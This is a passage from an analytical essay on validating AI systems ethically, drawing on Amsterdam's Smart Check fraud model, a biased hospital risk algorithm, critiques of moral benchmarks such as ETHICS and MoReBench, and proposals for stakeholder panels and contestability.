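Amsterdam tested for bias early, but it was slow to ask whether it should build the model at all. It began designing Smart Check in 2019 and first presented the plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021. The Participation Council's objections led to changes, such as dropping age as an input, but the city went ahead even though the council had called for it to stop. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. By then the city had spent years working on the project,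 which made it harder to reject.

Relying on people to correct an unfair model later is also risky. The hospital's doctors could override the software's ranking for many patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health within the same score bands would have made it 26.9%.

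Testing in stages still makes sense. Before its pilot, Amsterdam had investigators check the model's flags without consequences for the applicants. A developer can run both kinds of test this way first, and try the system on real cases only if it passes both. The developer then has to repeat both during the live trial, since good early results may not last.

Separate teams are worth having, provided they share their data. Outsiders may look for problems that the developers didn't think of. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, and the city later confirmed that it had never checked this. But privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city had to run their tests and send them the totals. In the hospital case, a separate fairness team with access only to insurance claims would have found that Black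 and white patients with the same score cost about the same, and would probably have approved the software.

The most defensible position is to keep separate criteria and verdicts for the two checks. None of the four challenges shows that one verdict can replace the other. Functional results can still be evidence for an ethical verdict, and the functional criterion itself needs ethical review. For the hospital software, this means recording separately whether it predicts the chosen outcome, whether that outcome suits the programme, and whether its errors fall more heavily on one group. The software did well on the first question and badly on the other two, which suggests changing the outcome it predicts and keeping the rest of the model.

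Obermeyer and colleagues tried this with the manufacturer, replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. In the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new index reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

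## What a passed ethics test says about right and wrong

Suppose the lender retrains its loan model and tests it on a much larger sample. The gap between the two groups' true positive rates is now clearly below the tolerance of 0.05, and the lender wants to announce that the model "is ethical". It could mean any of three claims:

1. The model met its criteria: the gap really is below 0.05.
2. The criteria express the principle: a gap below 0.05 is a good sign that the model treats applicants fairly.
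3. The principle is right: lenders ought to be fair in the sense that this lender has in mind.

A passed ethics test is direct evidence only that the system met the test's criterion. Whether that criterion captures the ethical principle it is meant to measure is a matter of construct validity and needs other evidence and arguments. Even if the system met the criterion and the criterion captures the principle, the principle can be wrong. Suppose a bank in 1960 held that no married woman should borrow without her husband's signature. The bank could have turned this principle into an exact criterion, and a model could have met it on every application, but the perfect score would not be evidence that the principle was right.

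Test results can still lead people to reconsider the other claims. When judge models marked chatbots down for explaining CPR, people could see that the criterion was flawed, but only because they already thought a chatbot should help in an emergency.

### The argument that nobody can benchmark ethics

*Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) argues that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. Its first point is that a benchmark needs correct answers. If a model labels a photograph of a zebra as a horse, the tester can count an error because there is a fact about what the photograph shows.

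Researchers looking for correct answers in ethics have often turned to moral dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian who wants the fewest deaths would act in both cases. A follower of Kant would refuse to push, because that would use a person merely as a means. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push the person.

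Philosophers use these cases to bring out such tensions. Philippa Foot invented the trolley problem while writing about abortion, and readers are less likely to have fixed opinions about trolleys. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that a dilemma has no right answer by design, so it is a mistake to use one as a test question.

Some researchers have used public opinion as a standard for ethical decisions. In the Moral Machine experiment, visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and some of the experimenters later proposed using the votes to automate such decisions. In *A Category Mistake* (Blog of the APA, 2022), LaCroix points out that the researchers wanted to know the ethically correct decision but found out what most respondents say they prefer. A carmaker whose car closely matched the votes could advertise it as more ethical than a rival's,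 although the company had measured only agreement with a survey.

Treating anyone's answers as morally correct, whether the majority's or experts', assumes that moral questions have correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni call this assumption moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false whatever people think of them. They criticize researchers for taking realism for granted, but don't argue that it is false. Philosophers dispute realism; emotivists, for example, think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false.

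People can test whether a model recognises pictures of unicorns, even though unicorns don't exist, so one could object that an ethics test doesn't need moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the pictures exist and that people largely agree on what counts as a unicorn. Without moral facts, a tester has only data about preferences or conventions, and should describe the data that way.

They add that a benchmark would fail even if moral facts existed, because a system in use can meet an unlimited variety of situations and test data will always miss some of the rare ones. A chess program in an unfamiliar position can at worst lose the game, but a self-driving car in an unfamiliar situation can kill someone.

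They propose asking which values a system is aligned with, and whose values those are, instead of whether the system is ethical. The carmaker would then have to report that its car is aligned with the values of visitors to a particular website, and a buyer could ask why those people should decide.

### How much the argument rules out

The argument is strong against the lender's announcement that its model "is ethical", but much weaker against ethical validation based on stated principles. Without relying on any moral fact, the lender could report that the gap was below 0.05, that it chose this criterion as its interpretation of fairness, and who advised it. Similarly, a food inspector can certify that a meal is vegetarian without deciding whether eating meat is wrong.

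LaCroix and Luccioni might not be satisfied, because they also object to ethics guidelines. They think guidelines turn some people's values into moral standards, and so still depend on a view about the nature of ethics. This objection is fair when a guideline covers what everyone ought to do, but weaker when a lender only reports whether it did what it promised.

The long-tail argument, that test data leaves out some situations, applies to functional tests too. The lender can still reasonably claim to measure its model's accuracy, even though its sample doesn't represent everyone who will ever apply. The argument is a good reason to limit what a tester infers from a pass, especially when the missing cases could involve serious harm.

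Talking about values instead of ethics also has a drawback. The bank of 1960 could have said that its criterion expressed its directors' values. This would have been more honest than calling the model ethical, but a woman it refused would still want to say that the directors were wrong.

### What moral facts would change

A realist can reply that the assumption is true. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truth to mathematics, where it doesn't matter whether a human or an AI proves a theorem. If the comparison is right, the third claim is true or false independently of anyone's opinion. But the paper concedes that what the real moral values are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions. A realist tester therefore still lacks the correct answers. The existence of correct answers doesn't make voting a good way to find them, any more than it would justify marking a maths exam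 by a vote among the students.

A person can mark moral answers as correct without being a realist. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) mentions quasi-realism, on which moral statements can be true or false in a minimal sense without being true in the stronger sense that realists intend. If ethics is a matter of social convention, as some relativists think, a good survey of a society's conventions would measure the right thing for that society. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that each of these theories has its own standard for a benchmark, so their claim that benchmarking would be impossible if realism were false is too strong. Their claim that researchers rarely specify which standard they are using is more defensible.

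### Tests that use clear cases

Most moral questions are not dilemmas. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help a user poison a neighbour's dog, and utilitarians and Kantians would both object, though for different reasons. Even *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), which holds that correct answers are generally unattainable in moral evaluation, makes an exception for extreme cases.

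A tester can use clear cases without settling why the wrong answers are wrong. Failing them is strong evidence against a model, because almost nobody would want to use a system that gets them wrong, but passing them is much weaker evidence in its favour. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real-life dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgments when people largely agreed. When people disagreed, the models failed to reflect the range of their views, and users may well want advice most in these cases.

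Wide agreement can also be mistaken. Many of the bank's customers in 1960 might have approved of its rule about husbands.

### The ETHICS benchmark

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, the best-known test of this kind, which measures whether language models can predict widespread moral judgments. Its five parts cover justice, deontology (the ethics of duties), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In one deontology item, someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon says no because he walked it yesterday, and the model has to decide whether the excuse is reasonable.

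Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 random items from each of the three parts of ETHICS named after moral theories (*Is ETHICS about ethics?*, 2024). They disagreed with the crowdworkers' labels on 19% of the utilitarianism items. They also found that 18% of the deontology items needed no ethical reasoning, only knowledge of what is physically impossible. Another 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items needed more context.

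They also argue that the items don't test the theories they are named after. The utilitarianism items ask which of two situations is more pleasant, but only some utilitarians think that pleasure is all that matters. The deontology items test whether a model can follow rules, which some utilitarians also want people to do. A high score would support the first of the three claims but not the second.

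The 19% figure comes from 100 items, so the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. Some of the disagreement may also be a matter of taste, since training in philosophy doesn't make someone an authority on which of two evenings is more pleasant. That would still be a problem for the benchmark, because it marks one answer as correct. If the philosophers were right about all 19%, a model with perfect judgment would score only 81% on that part.

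Researchers still use ETHICS. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored between 89% and 96% depending on the prompting method, which leaves little room to distinguish better models. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses the commonsense part and states that higher accuracy "indicates stronger ethical alignment". Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin didn't check that part, so its labels may be better than those they did check. Even with perfect labels, the test would measure knowledge of moral norms, not conduct.

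### What came after it

No single benchmark has replaced ETHICS. *JETHICS* (2025) uses the same categories for a Japanese dataset. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) revised ETHICS by selecting 500 items that seemed to need moral judgment. Three people labelled each item and gave reasons. The researchers used the majority label for comparison but did not treat it as the moral truth.

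Three leading models matched the majority of annotators on 88% to 89% of the items, but often for different reasons. In one item, a driver says he needn't pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the deontology items, the annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

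Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement on answers shouldn't count as alignment. The evidence supports this, but the human annotators also differed from one another. When they chose which moral principles applied to a deontology item, the overlap between two people was 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly higher than the 0.235 between a person and a model. The annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so another group might have given different reasons.

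*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning instead of checking for a single correct answer. For each of 1,000 scenarios, moral philosophy experts listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and gave each a weight. A judge model checks which of these criteria the reasoning meets. To test whether the scoring favours one conclusion, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, so arguments for either side could score about equally well.

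This is an improvement for disputed cases, but experts still decide which considerations count. Of the 53 experts, 83% were from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. A separate set of 150 scenarios tests whether a model can reason according to a named moral theory. A model can pass that test even if the theory is wrong, much as the lender can test for its own understanding of fairness whether or not that understanding is right.

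Other tests don't use a list of good considerations. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses a form of paired testing. It changes details that shouldn't matter morally and checks whether the model still picks out the same moral features. Somebody has to decide which details don't matter, and a model with consistently terrible views could pass.

### Whose principles count

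People who accept the same principles may still rank them differently. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, with 829 participants in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant made 11 choices between pairs of imaginary AI systems. Each system had four ethical features, drawn from a list of 11 common principles.

From the choices, the researchers estimated a weight for each principle. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the total weights of the two systems' features, the chance that someone chooses the first system is

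$$P = \frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1} + e^{V_2}}$$

Privacy had the highest weight, 0.226, followed by fairness and transparency. Solidarity had the lowest, which the researchers set to 0. If two systems share three features and the fourth is privacy for one and solidarity for the other, the formula gives the first a 56% chance of being the favourite. So the ranking is clear on average, but most of the preferences behind it are weak.

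The same calculation gives about 60% for Australia and 52% for China. Some of the difference between countries may arise because the Chinese participants came from a different survey platform. Priorities also depended on the system's purpose. Fairness came first when the system assessed loan applications, while avoiding harm became more important in medicine.

Carroll and colleagues also sorted the participants into four groups. They call the largest group (47%) "ethically disengaged" because it showed no clear preference except for responsibility. They suggest these people may trust institutions to oversee AI. But people who were bored and chose almost at random would produce a similar result.

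Developers may also have different priorities from the public. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed AI practitioners and a representative sample of Americans. In the representative sample, 76% put safety among their five most important values. Practitioners chose safety less often and fairness more often. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public was almost evenly split. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of the profession.

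Given this disagreement, the lender can't defend its priorities by saying that everybody shares them. But the disagreement doesn't show that right and wrong differ from one country or profession to another, since some of these people may be mistaken.

Taking a majority vote doesn't always solve the problem, because, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, combined judgments can be inconsistent. Suppose three reviewers agree that a refusal is fair only if the lender's information was accurate and the lender was entitled to use it:

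| | Accurate? | Entitled to use it? | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority is not. A model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

### Procedures in place of agreement

Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model gives answers within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. Of the 69 evaluation papers they reviewed, 75% compared models with supposedly correct answers and only 15% tested whether the answers were reasonable. Their standard allows for honest disagreement, but somebody has to decide which answers are acceptable.

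One way to decide is to involve the people the system affects. The lender could pay borrowers, refused applicants and debt advisers to discuss the criteria before it chooses them. But it shouldn't settle every question by a vote. In Carroll and colleagues' study, 13% of participants cared about privacy far more than anything else, and a majority could outvote them. The panel also needs some power over the outcome. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about its fraud model but ran the pilot despite their objections.

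Jakesch and colleagues don't think agreement alone can justify a requirement either. They suggest that guidelines could have developers justify any choice that goes against a commonly held preference. If most borrowers wanted privacy to come before accuracy and the lender decided otherwise, the lender would have to publish its reasons, and borrowers could dispute them.

Contestability lets people object after a system is released, including people whom no panel represented. A rejected applicant should be able to challenge the criterion as well as the facts in her file. She might argue, for example, that medical debt shouldn't count against her. Her challenge is worth little unless the person who answers it can change the criterion.

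These procedures can't prove that a principle is right. A panel can be as wrong as a board of directors, and someone has to choose its members. But the procedures make it easier to find mistakes that the tests can't detect. If many applicants win challenges over medical debts, the lender has a good reason to change its criterion, even if the model has passed every test.
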